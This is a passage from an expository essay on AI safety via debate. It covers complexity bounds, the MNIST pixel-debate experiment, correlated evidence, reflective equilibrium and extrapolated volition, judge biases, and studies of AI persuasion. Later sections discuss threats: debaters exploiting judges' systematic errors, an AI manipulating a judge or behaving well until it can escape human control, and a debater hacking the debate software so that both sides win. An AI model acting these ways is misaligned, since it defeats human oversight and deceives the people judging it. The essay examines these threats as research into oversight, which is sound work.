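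This is hardly less work than reading the string when it has ten bits, but a million-bit string takes only about twenty splits. By the lower bound of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, any judge would need to read at least twenty bits in the million-bit case.

Kovařík and Carey left claims that bind a debater out of their model to keep it simple, but they think such claims are probably critical to the success of debate. Their negative results therefore apply to debates limited to raw facts. The result that debates can solve any problem in PSPACE (Theorem 1) assumes that debaters can say much more.

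### Debates about handwritten digits

Feature debate is modelled on an experiment that Irving and colleagues reported in 2018. They used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge saw only the pixels that the debaters revealed, four or six in total. The debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the pen stroke, and they couldn't lie about them.

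The judge was a small neural network that Irving and colleagues trained to recognize digits from four or six randomly chosen stroke pixels and then kept fixed. They assigned one debater to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. Each debater chose its pixels with a search program, not a trained network. The program tried 10,000 continuations per move and could use the judge to evaluate how each would end. This made the play close to optimal, so the experiment mostly tested how good play affects a weak judge.

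| Pixels | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, liar not committed | Honest wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the last column, the liar had to name its false digit before either player revealed a pixel, and the judge then compared only the two claimed digits. Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies, and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine succeeded. In the column before it, the liar did not name a digit, and won if the judge's best guess among all ten digits was wrong.

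Commitment matters so much because it lets the honest debater know what to refute. If the image is a 4 and the liar has said 9, the honest debater can use all its pixels to distinguish a 4 from a 9. Without a commitment, the same two or three pixels have to rule out all nine other digits, and the liar can wait to see which digit they fail to rule out. Alice's claims about groups of bits committed her in the same way.

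Speaking order also mattered less with commitment. With six pixels and no commitment, the honest debater won 81.5% of the time when it went second but only 67.4% when it went first. With commitment, it won 90.4% of the time going second and 87.4% going first. By Kovařík and Carey's test, the committed debates should be more likely to favor the true answer, and the honest debater did win more of them.

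Most of the lies that still worked were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, and a 5 was especially easy to pass off as an 8. The honest debater's best reply would have been to show a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, but the rules allowed debaters to reveal only pixels with ink. This restriction was unfair to the honest side, as the rocket question was, and Irving and colleagues think it is why the lies succeeded.

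We can infer little about human judges from the experiment. Its judge had no opinions about the subject, and every statement was a fact about an image. The judge was also trained on random pixels, so, like the judge in feature debate, it did not account for why it was being shown particular ones. Researchers have since moved on to debates in language, including those in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

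Irving and colleagues also built a website where two people argue in words over whether a photo shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge. They played it only informally, but found it extremely difficult to lie once the debaters knew how to play. For example, Alice says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob has to explain the green, so he says it's a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would continue above or below the rectangle. Every lie Bob adds has to fit the rest of the picture. The limit of one pixel hardly matters, because if Alice lies about a pixel's colour, Bob can reveal that pixel and win. If he doesn't, he effectively concedes that the colour is what she says it is.

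### Evidence that has to be weighed together

In all these examples the dispute eventually comes down to one fact. But a doctor making a diagnosis or a historian dating a manuscript may have twenty weak pieces of evidence, none of which decides the question on its own.

The easy case is independent evidence, where each piece multiplies the odds by some factor regardless of the others. Kovařík and Carey show that each debater should then reveal their strongest pieces, and that the speaking order makes no difference. The judge's error depends on how much evidence each side has left unrevealed at the end, so a short debate can favour a side with a few strong facts over a side with many weaker ones. Suppose the odds start even, Alice has twelve facts that each double the odds of "yes", and Bob has three that each quadruple the odds of "no". A judge who knew all fifteen facts would put the odds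 at 4,096 to 64 in favour of yes, a probability of about 98%. After three turns each, the judge has seen only three of Alice's facts but all of Bob's, so the odds of yes are 8 to 64, a probability of about 11%.

More turns would fix this, since Bob runs out of facts after three. A short debate is also nearly enough for some questions. If each feature can matter at most half as much as the one before, and each statement reveals one more binary digit of a feature, the maximum error shrinks quickly as the number of turns grows. When each debater has 16 turns, the error is at most a sixteenth of f's possible range.

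Alice could also summarize all her evidence and let Bob attack the summary, though this is sure to work only when considerations simply add up. Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that Bob can attack a weak point only if Alice has overstated it. They noted that people are often bad at judging probabilistic arguments, and wanted experiments before anyone relied on this approach.

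How well Bob can check a summary depends on how many errors it would take to make its conclusion false. In an example from Li and colleagues, a claim is true if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. If Alice says two thirds of the papers do both, but the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers she cites must be bad. Bob can find one by checking a few at random. If she cites 50 out of 99, a single bad paper may make the claim false, and Bob may have to check all 50 to find it.

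Correlated evidence is harder. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an AI system has written ten research papers, each with some evidence that its successor isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). All ten papers might assume the same theory of how AI systems behave. For example, if each paper doubles the odds that the successor is safe and the papers are independent, even odds become 1,024 to 1. But if they all rest on one doubtful assumption, they may be worth little more than a single paper, and the odds are closer to 2 to 1. The combined estimate can therefore be badly wrong even if every paper is correct about its own evidence.

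Bowkis and colleagues argue that debate has no good way to handle claims that rest on probabilistic evidence. A debate breaks a claim down into a deductive argument, whose conclusion is true if its steps are. With probabilistic evidence, the steps produce probabilities, and combining them correctly requires knowing how they depend on each other. Some of these dependencies are hard to find, because three pieces of evidence can be independent in every pair but dependent as a group, like three random bits whose sum must be even.

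I think this is a serious objection, though debate can partly address it. Bob can say that all ten papers rely on the same theory, and the judge can check whether they do. It is harder to decide how much to discount the papers for that. Alice says the odds are 300 to 1 and Bob says 5 to 1, and there may be no smaller question that would settle who is closer. The judge in feature debate doesn't have this problem, because Kovařík and Carey's model supplies the correct probability of every combination of features. A human judge has to get those probabilities another way, and if the debaters supply them, they need checking too.

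Bowkis and colleagues suggest that Bayesian belief networks, diagrams of how uncertain claims depend on one another, might help. Kovařík and Carey had also suggested modelling debates this way, with arguments as claims about points in the network, but they warned that such networks take a lot of computation to use and are difficult to obtain. An AI could also pick out the few papers that matter most, which would leave fewer dependencies to consider, but you would have to trust its choice.

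Irving and colleagues found a similar problem with simulations that involve chance. Halving the dispute works only if every step has one correct result. If every step includes some random noise, Alice can choose the noise so that each step looks plausible but the outcome is extremely unlikely, like a hundred coin tosses that all come up heads. Bob can't point to a wrong step because no single step is wrong. He might find a statistic that reveals the manipulation, but Irving and colleagues doubt that one always exists, and they left the problem open.

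### Questions too deep for the debate

As in the board game limited to 100 moves, a debater should be able to win by showing that the debate is too short to settle the question. Irving and colleagues give the reason: "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous." In the vacation debate, Alice might say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. Bob would then have to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets.

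Alice has to show that a line of argument matters, not just that it goes on too long. For example, professional games of Go rarely last more than 400 moves, but people have constructed artificial ones that last more than 10⁴⁷. Nobody needs to worry about these when judging a position, because good players don't play that way.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a small game in which one player wants a high final score and the other a low one. The debate is about whether best play leads to a score of 4 or less. It allows only two moves, but some lines of play take three. If the low player can reach a 4 or a 2 within two moves, the answer is yes and the longer lines don't matter. But suppose the low player can avoid a three-move line only by accepting a 10. The high player can then steer the game into that line and stop there, which proves that two moves aren't enough.

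The parity question fits this proposal well. If the debaters can only reveal bits and have six turns between them, "50%" is both the honest answer and the winning one. The proposal is a bad fit for the rocket question, because the judge ends up more than 99% sure of the wrong answer and doesn't realize that anything is missing. Alice would have to persuade the judge that seven unchecked systems are a reason to withhold judgement rather than to expect a fault.

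Rewarding debaters for admitting ignorance may also make stalling more attractive. A losing debater could use up the time with distractions and then claim that the question was too hard for the time available. The judge would have to distinguish between a question that is really too hard and one that a debater has made look too hard.

Users would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance so often that the debates became useless, but they might not notice if Alice gave a definite answer when she should have admitted she couldn't support it, and Bob had no way to win by pointing this out.

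## Is there a single verdict that a judge would reach on reflection?

The questions in the previous section had right answers before anyone debated them. For example, all ten systems on the rocket worked, whatever the judge came to believe. A question like "Should we interview Eve?" may have no right answer apart from what people would think after reflecting on it. In that case, debate can approximate the idealized verdict only if reflection leads to a single verdict. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether it does, mostly in work on what makes a person's life go well.

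### Facts, reasoning and values

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart. She doesn't know that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. This information is all she lacks. If she learned it, she would presumably drop the plan, because she already wanted a good marriage.

Suppose instead that she knows how badly they get on, but thinks that leaving him would waste the eight years they have spent together. A friend could correct her reasoning by pointing out that the eight years are gone either way. This case is less clear, though, because she may not have made a mistake if she values loyalty for its own sake.

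Now suppose she spends ten years at a research station in Antarctica and comes to love solitude so much that marriage to anyone seems a burden. She has learned what solitude is like, but she has also become a different sort of person. It's far from obvious that the woman who never left home should do what this other self would want.

"What she would want with full information and unlimited time" covers all three cases but is most convincing in the first. The definition in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* removes a person's ignorance, biases and lack of time, but it doesn't limit how much the person may change in the process.

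### Reflective equilibrium and full information

The term "reflective equilibrium" comes from the philosopher John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). You start with judgements about particular cases and look for principles that would explain them. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, you revise whichever you are less sure of, and you continue until nothing needs revising. For example, you may accept the principle that people should keep their promises, but also judge that it's fine to miss a lunch date to drive a neighbour to hospital. You would probably keep the judgement and add an exception to the principle.

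A judge reflecting on values has to decide how much a simple principle should count against a strong intuition. If the right answer about values is by definition whatever reflection produces, nothing outside the reflection can show that one weighting is better than another. In physics, by contrast, we can compare ways of reasoning by checking which predicts experiments best. Rawls set aside the question of whether different people would end up with the same principles.

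Irving and Askell's definition is closer to full-information accounts of a person's good. Norlin (1995) summarizes these as holding that what is good for you is roughly what you would want for yourself if you fully understood, in imagination as well as intellect, your situation and the lives you could lead. Richard Brandt counted as rational the desires that survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly confronts the relevant facts. Peter Railton asked what your fully informed self would want your actual self to want. This can differ from what your fully informed self wants for itself, since it has no use for a dictionary but might well want you to buy one.

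These accounts are attractive because they make a person's good depend on something in that person. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) points out that if a standard had no connection to your motives, it would be unclear why you should care about it. Likewise, an AI system should give the judge's own considered answer rather than one its developers prefer.

### Which fully informed self?

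J. David Velleman objected to Brandt that a fact can be presented vividly in many ways, which affect people differently. A table of a slaughterhouse's output, a floor plan and a film shot inside it may all be accurate, yet someone who has seen all three could want different things depending on which they keep in mind. The instruction to "confront the facts" is therefore indefinite unless it specifies how the facts are presented. In a debate, the debaters choose how to present them to the judge.

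Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the whole approach unworkable. To compare two lives, you would need to know what each is like from the inside, but knowing too much about the alternatives makes this impossible for some lives. You can't experience the life of a monk who has never doubted his faith while remembering twenty years as an atheist. You could perhaps live each life in turn, forget it before the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But you would then remember several selves who each judged by their own standards, and you would need another standard to choose among them. Sobel also argues that the limitations the account removes help shape how we value things, so it's hard to say, for example, what someone who could never die or fail would think of courage.

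A person has to take in information in some order, and what comes early can change how the rest strikes them. Someone who reads the Stoics before making a fortune may become a different adviser from someone who makes the fortune first, even if both end up with the same memories. This complicates a thought that *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) describes as natural, that we could evaluate our options well if only we had enough information about them at once.

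Rosati also questions whether a fully informed version of you would have any authority over you, even if there were exactly one. According to Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Rosati argues that a full-information account identifies you with your current motives, while you may have ideals about what kind of person to be that conflict with them. Beaulieu replies that the account can count those ideals among your motives. This helps the woman in the marriage example if she has always hoped to become more independent, because the Antarctic self is then someone she wanted to be. It helps less if her ideals conflict with each other, or if ten years of solitude would change them too.

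If people choose their own idealization, they may choose badly, because their present views about how to reflect may be confused or mistaken, as when someone refuses to hear any evidence against their church. If we ask what they would choose after reflecting well, we must already know what counts as reflecting well. Their approval of the process afterwards isn't enough either, because converts to almost any cult are glad they converted.

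A more modest approach is to take small steps that the person would approve in advance, such as getting some sleep, calming down and reading the relevant report. The first few steps are hard to object to, but later ones require deciding whether the ideal reasoner should be more compassionate or more detached, which is already a question about values.

Reflection can still rule out many verdicts even when it doesn't single one out. For example, under most reasonable idealizations, an employer would conclude that the name on a résumé shouldn't matter.

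### When the order of arguments decides

Suppose a housing officer has one flat to allocate. The Okafors have waited six years, and the council promised them the next flat. The Lindqvists have waited two months, but their home is damp and their daughter has asthma. In a debate over who should get the flat, Alice argues for the Okafors and Bob for the Lindqvists, and nobody disputes the facts.

Suppose Bob speaks first. He says that an emergency room treats a patient with a heart attack before someone with a cut finger who arrived earlier, because queues are for people with similar needs. The officer agrees that urgent need comes first. Alice then brings up the promise. The officer now sees it as a promise about a place in the queue, and concludes that it must give way to urgent need just as the queue does. The officer gives the flat to the Lindqvists and apologizes to the Okafors.

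Now suppose Alice speaks first. She says the Okafors turned down another flat because of the council's promise, and that a promise is worthless if the council can drop it whenever someone needier appears. The officer agrees that the promise is binding. Bob then brings up the emergency room. The officer answers that hospitals don't promise anyone the next place, so the comparison fails. The Okafors get the flat, and the council sends someone to deal with the damp.

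The officer heard the same two arguments both times, and neither contained a falsehood. Each line of reasoning is consistent, and the officer could defend either decision at length. A third argument might lead the officer to the same decision in both cases, but such an argument may not exist.

The judge in Kovařík and Carey's feature debate can't behave like this, because its estimate depends only on which facts are known. Speaking order affects the estimate only by changing which facts the debaters reveal. In the notation of the complexity argument, where H is the judge, H(x, y) equals H(y, x). The two differ for the housing officer, because the first argument changes the standard the officer uses to weigh the second.

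This affects the claim that one path through the tree of arguments stands in for the whole tree. Working backward from the tips still shows who wins under optimal play, which in the housing debate is whoever speaks first. But we can't say what the officer would conclude after reading the entire tree without specifying the order in which they read it. Ten arguments can be read in 3,628,800 orders. An officer with unlimited time could try them all, but would then have to decide what to make of the conflicting results, and that decision might depend on which order came last.

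The debaters therefore choose the path of the judge's reflection, though neither controls it completely because they take turns. This may be fairer than having a single adviser choose the whole path, but it doesn't make the resulting path the right one. *A pluralist perspective on AI Alignment* favours debate because it allows deliberation in the style of reflective equilibrium. Debate does resemble reflective equilibrium, since objections make the judge revise principles and judgements in turn, but it can also lead to more than one equilibrium.

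Swapping the speaking order, as Kovařík and Carey suggest, would expose the problem in the housing case. But Bob might make a comparison so striking that he wins whether he speaks first or second, even though an officer who had spent a quiet week thinking about promises beforehand would have rejected it.

### Extrapolating values directly

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed making idealized values the goal of a very powerful AI. The AI would model people's minds and work out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act where the results agree.

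Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in Yudkowsky's terms Fred's volition is to have box B. Fred also decides to kill Steve. He says someone needs to stop Steve from hurting people, but this is a rationalization of his hatred for Steve. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow it. Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it. Concluding that Fred wants box B requires only one extra fact, but leaving out the killing requires someone to decide that Fred's hope to outgrow his hatred counts for more than the hatred.

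Yudkowsky said a person's extrapolated wishes have "spread" when they are unpredictable, "muddle" when they contradict each other, and "distance" when they would be hard to explain to the person as they are now. The housing officer's wishes have a lot of spread. If spread and muddle become too large, the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess.

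He also suggested, provisionally, that preventing something should require less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That may be a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake now, but it's probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

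Different starting procedures might still lead to different endpoints, each the best by its own standard. Yudkowsky was content with that as long as every endpoint was a nice place to live. But judging whether an endpoint is nice requires a standard that doesn't depend on the endpoints, and the extrapolation was supposed to provide that standard.

Debate is trained on the verdicts of real people who have read the arguments, and doesn't try to compute what a wiser version of them would think. A second model may predict most of those verdicts during training, but trainers can check its predictions by asking the people. They couldn't do this for a prediction about what someone would think after a thousand years of reflection.

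Debate also comes close to Yudkowsky's rule for dealing with other people, which is not to extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend's decision is final. Similarly, an argument that doesn't convince the judge in a debate doesn't count, even if it would have convinced a wiser judge.

The drawback is that debate may not change the judge's views very much. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800, and thinks that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A judge from 1800 might well have ruled against it after any debate short enough to read. Yudkowsky wanted his procedure to include the moral growth that such a judge had yet to go through, but debate can include only the growth that its arguments produce in the judge.

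### Whose reflection?

Even if each person had a single idealized verdict, those verdicts might differ from person to person. Irving and Askell mention the trust game, in which an investor hands over money and a trustee decides how much to return. In one community, the correct answer may be at least half, while another community may have a different norm. Judges from the two communities could be fully informed and free of bias and still disagree. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list "plural and contested values" as an obstacle to human supervision, separate from biased judgement.

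Adding judges helps with errors but not with disagreements about values. If each judge independently has a 60% chance of finding the right answer, a majority of 101 judges will find it about 98% of the time, an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem. If there is no right answer and 60% of people have values that favour Alice's side, a random panel of 101 will still rule for Alice about 98% of the time, but the vote then shows only which values are more common, and we can't distinguish the two cases from the vote alone.

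Yudkowsky suggested that a strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60%, so he didn't want a plain majority vote. A standard debate doesn't weigh preferences by strength or clarity. The people who pick the judges and set the voting rule decide whose values count and how much.

### Inaction and easier questions

Irving and Askell don't expect humans to have any philosophically consistent set of values. They argue that debate doesn't need one, because a conversation aimed at convincing someone makes sense even if that person relies on intuition and emotion. They are right about the conversation, but if there is no idealized verdict, it's unclear what a debate about values should approximate or how anyone could tell that it had gone wrong. Partial standards such as the résumé test help with some questions, but not with deciding who should get the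 flat.

An AI can't always follow Irving and Askell's advice to choose something reasonable on both views or hand the question back to people. For example, a driver whose brakes have failed has to swerve left or right. But Irving and Askell believe that for long-term safety, doing nothing is usually a safe fallback while people gather more data and deliberate. Inaction may not be the best choice, but it leaves the world roughly as it would be without a powerful AI.

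The argument for delay is most persuasive for drastic and irreversible actions. It is less persuasive in the housing case, where delay keeps the flat empty while one family lives in the damp and the other is still waiting. Delay also favours whoever prefers the status quo, which gives a debater on that side another reason to stall.

The system also has to detect when it should stop. In the housing debate, the officer ends up confident either way, so a single transcript doesn't show that the other order would have reversed the decision. Trainers would have to repeat important debates with different orders and judges, and treat conflicting verdicts as a reason to wait. They would also have to reward a debater for saying that the answer depends on which values the judge puts first.

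Another option is to use debate only for questions where reflection plausibly converges on one answer. Irving and Askell are willing to give up on some types of question, and they suggest that research on how people weigh moral considerations could help predict where disagreement will last. Debate would still cover mathematics, much of science, and perhaps the clearer moral cases.

Convergence is hard to test. If a hundred debates with different judges and orders all end the same way, reflection may have converged, or the judges may share a bias that every winning debater has learned to use. Facts and values are also hard to separate. Irving and Askell don't think a machine learning model can do it cleanly, because people's values depend on so many facts about the world. A debate could be limited to a factual question, such as which of two economic policies would create more jobs, leaving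 out which is better. But a person would then have to weigh the jobs against the policies' other effects without a debate to help.

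## What happens if the judge is biased or easily persuaded?

Even on questions where everyone would agree after full reflection, the judge of a debate hasn't done that reflection and reads the transcript with their existing beliefs and habits of thought. A dishonest debater can exploit the judge's faults, though an honest opponent can correct some of them.

### A true premise that the judge rejects

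Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether you believe its conclusion rather than whether the conclusion follows. For example, "All mammals can walk, whales are mammals, so whales can walk" is valid reasoning from a false premise. Someone with belief bias calls the reasoning bad because they know whales can't walk. The same person may also accept bad reasoning when they agree with its conclusion. Irving and colleagues list belief bias first among their reasons to worry about debate. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, her opponent Bob may have no argument that would change the judge's mind.

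The problem is worse because debates are short. Debaters use their few statements on what they disagree about, so Bob's argument may rest on a premise that he and Alice both accept but the judge doesn't. Suppose the question is whether to take antibiotics for a cold, and the judge thinks antibiotics kill viruses. Alice says to take them. Bob replies that viruses cause colds. That would settle the matter for a doctor, but this judge takes it as support for Alice, who doesn't have to defend the judge's mistake or even mention it.

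Bob can spend a turn explaining what antibiotics do, but only if he realizes that the judge needs to hear it. Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes an informal debate at OpenAI that went wrong in this way. Two experts argued about a question in theoretical computer science in front of a layperson, and one of them lied. The layperson misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest expert didn't know what the judge was thinking, so never corrected an easily fixed misunderstanding. In the next debate, the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it identified the liar.

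Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, favour and remember information that supports what you already believe, and to discount the rest. Irving and Askell worry about a judge who accepts misleading evidence and then rejects the argument that shows why it's misleading. With such a judge, refuting a lie is harder than telling it, which is the reverse of debate's central claim.

Irving and colleagues cite some research on reducing belief bias, but it is patchy. People scored higher on science tests when the instructions asked about knowledge rather than belief. Two studies found that time pressure affects belief bias, and a third didn't. Another found that strong negative emotions reduce it, though it isn't clear that judges should be upset deliberately. Trained debaters would discover such effects, since anything that changes how the judge reasons can win debates. This helps honest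 debaters if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and dishonest ones otherwise.

### Debate as an amplifier

Irving and Askell think of debate as an amplifier. A judge who is biased but willing to adjust when someone points out the bias may reach an unbiased verdict. If a judge can check facts but doesn't know where to look, the honest debater can point to them. But a judge who readily accepts statements that reinforce a prejudice may end up more prejudiced than before, because the debater who reinforces it best will win. If they are right, debate works only for judges above some threshold of ability.

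They caution that the threshold model is "only intuition". The region around the threshold could be very large, in which case debate would help most judges only some of the time. The threshold could also differ so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. For example, someone who judges debates about tax law well might judge debates about immigration badly.

Irving and Askell would look for "superjudges", people who are clearly above the threshold. The idea is modelled on Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and continued to do so for years. Brief training in probability also improved ordinary forecasters' predictions, and the benefit was still present a year or two later.

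Superjudges would be harder to identify than superforecasters because forecasts eventually turn out right or wrong, whereas debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can look up. Experimenters therefore have to start with questions where they know the answer and the judge doesn't, and hope that the judge's skill carries over. They also need skilled debaters. If the debaters assigned to lie are out of practice, the honest debaters will win, even if a better liar would have fooled the same judges.

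Irving and colleagues suggest testing amplification more directly. Experimenters would choose a subject on which people's unaided answers are biased and see whether the bias shrinks or grows as the debate lengthens from one statement to two or three.

### A thousand errors in a million

In the prime-counting debate, the judge's one wrong belief was enough for Alice to win with a false total. A real judge is likely to have many more. Suppose a debate can end at any of a million small, checkable questions, and the judge answers 99.9% of them correctly. The judge would still get 1,000 wrong, but would have about a 90% chance of a perfect score on a random sample of 100.

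Alice may be able to steer the debate to hundreds of these mistakes, and she needs only one. She doesn't have to know about it beforehand, because some of her lies in training will happen to end at one of the judge's mistakes, and the learning algorithm will reinforce the lies that win. So a judge can approve of an answer because it is correct or because the debater has exploited a mistake, and as Bowkis and colleagues argue, human approval doesn't indicate correctness on tasks this hard to supervise.

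Using more judges may help, depending on what causes their mistakes. Suppose three judges each have an independent 30% chance of getting a question wrong, perhaps because they are tired or misread a line. The majority is wrong if all three are wrong (0.3³ = 2.7%) or exactly two are (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 18.9%). This gives the majority a 21.6% chance of being wrong, compared with 30% for a single judge.

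Suppose the same 30% of questions fool every judge. The majority is then wrong 30% of the time, however many judges there are. This is systematic error, and a dishonest debater can exploit it by learning which questions will fool the panel. Voting can also make errors more likely. If a question fools 70% of people, it fools the majority of a random panel of three 78.4% of the time.

Bowkis and colleagues expect systematic errors in what they call fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success. They think alignment research involves many of these.

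Irving and colleagues suggest giving more weight to better judges, if we can tell who they are. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda on the limits of human supervision, suggests testing other methods, such as weighting judgements by confidence and letting judges discuss a question before they answer. Discussion can help if one judge has noticed something the others missed, but the others may talk that judge out of it. Weighting by confidence works only if judges are less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

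### When checking makes people surer of a wrong answer

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied how well people check answers from an AI that they know is usually right.

Recchia and colleagues first reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest, which would weaken the experiment as evidence that people can question a fallible expert and work out when to believe it. On exam-style multiple-choice questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong, and they did best when they sent none.

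Copying the model is enough to produce the original result. Suppose a person knows half the answers and guesses the rest from four options, scoring 62.5%, and the model has a 70% chance of being right on any question. If the person answers what they know and copies the model otherwise, they score 85% without checking any of the model's claims. Once the model can answer every question the person can, this strategy amounts to accepting all of the model's answers.

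The reanalysis doesn't prove that people did this, since difficult questions would probably lead to both more messages and more mistakes. The pattern was also absent from a second set of questions, about long stories that people didn't have time to read. People would have known hardly any of those answers, so copying only the ones they didn't know would have been little use.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, a constructed language. In the first, 192 people chatted with GPT-3.5 before answering. Half of them also read a model-written argument for each option, in effect a very short debate. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it scored 69%, and those who also read the two arguments scored 73%. The arguments may have helped a little, but neither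 group was more accurate than the model alone.

The main experiment gave 106 freelancers more time and better tools. For each of 48 questions, they went through the following steps:

1. They stated how likely they thought each option was.
2. They read GPT-4's answer, knowing that its answers were correct most of the time but not always. Half the participants also got research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.
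3. They revised their probabilities.
4. They spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, and gave their final probabilities.

The group with the research questions got 73% right and the group without them got 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accepting every GPT-4 answer would have scored 75%.

After doing their research, people on average became more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped somewhat. But many people treated finding no contradiction as confirmation. One participant found nothing that "specifically disputed" the AI's wrong answer and concluded that it was correct. On the twelve questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts also thought only 39% of the research questions it suggested would point a non-expert in a useful direction.

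Recchia and colleagues stress that these methods are simple and that the results show little about stronger ones, such as debates with several turns. In a real debate, Bob would point to the false claim, so a layperson wouldn't have to find it alone in 20 minutes. The judge would also see two AIs disagree, so a belief that AI is usually right wouldn't favour either of them.

This second advantage disappears if the judge knows, or thinks they know, which answer the developers' main system would give. For example, someone deciding whether a powerful model is safe may already trust it because it has been right about so much else.

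### Persuasion without an opponent

In those experiments, people checked an AI that was trying to give the right answer. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when an AI tries to persuade.

Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for around 14 minutes, and rated it again. Some of the persuaders were elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with an unrelated chat. AI models raised it by about 14 points.

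Many of the debaters then returned for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations, but they still lost to it. In another condition, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages about as long as the debaters' and take about as long to reply.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Points behind unrestricted AI |
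|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

When the AI was held to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Across all the persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up, which suggests that they could hardly tell accurate claims from false ones.

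This is a bad sign for consultancy, in which a single AI advises the judge and may be arguing for a wrong answer. It is weaker evidence about debate, because no opponent answered the AI. Two equally persuasive debaters might largely offset each other's influence on the judge, and the experiments can't show whether any remaining influence would favour the truth. They do suggest that true claims have little advantage until someone challenges the false ones, so an honest debater would have to win by refuting its opponent.

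The topics were also policy proposals with no agreed right answer, so someone who moved 14 points may have moved towards their idealized verdict or away from it. Among participants who answered again after a median of ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But if the trainers record the verdict as soon as a debate ends, the judge's later changes of mind won't affect the training.

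Debate should limit how much a debater gains by making many claims, because one refuted claim is supposed to be enough to lose, and each extra claim is another one the opponent can refute. If judges go by their overall impression instead, a debater gains by making more claims than the opponent has time to answer.

### Manipulating the judge outright

A debater might also try to control the judge. Irving and colleagues consider the possibility that a very capable AI with harmful goals could use text alone to talk a person into doing something dangerous. Current AI can already influence small decisions, though that is a long way from persuading someone to do something dangerous. In another of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people who had talked to an AI gave Save the Children about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who had talked to a professional canvasser.

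Irving and colleagues think it unlikely that a single short sentence could take control of someone. If statements are short, a debater needs several of them to manipulate the judge, and the opponent can win by telling the judge what is happening before the manipulation is complete. The trainers might also notice when manipulation first succeeds, for example if whichever debater spoke first suddenly started to win every time.

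This reply assumes that the judge is still willing to listen to Bob. Shorter, slower messages made the AI in the persuasion experiments less effective, but it was still about as persuasive as the coached debaters. A dishonest Bob can also accuse an honest Alice of manipulation, and the judge must then decide whom to believe. If one success is enough for an AI to escape human control, watching for a run of wins wouldn't help against an AI that behaves well until it is sure of success.

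Irving and colleagues also worry that a debater could suddenly start trying to manipulate the judge. Training is safer if both debaters stay honest throughout, and also if debate can correct one that doesn't. But if the debaters' honesty is the only reason nothing has gone wrong, a sudden change in their behaviour would probably go uncorrected.

The same problem arises with the software that runs the debates. Alice might hack it so that both debaters win forever. Bob could win the current debate by exposing her, but if she succeeds, the game is no longer zero-sum and he has no reason to object.

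### Arguments that survive some mistakes

If judges can't avoid mistakes, perhaps debates can tolerate some. When people know where a mistake occurs, they can change the question, for example by removing names from résumés before a recruiter sees them. In 2025, Hilton and Irving proposed a way to handle mistakes when nobody knows where they occur.

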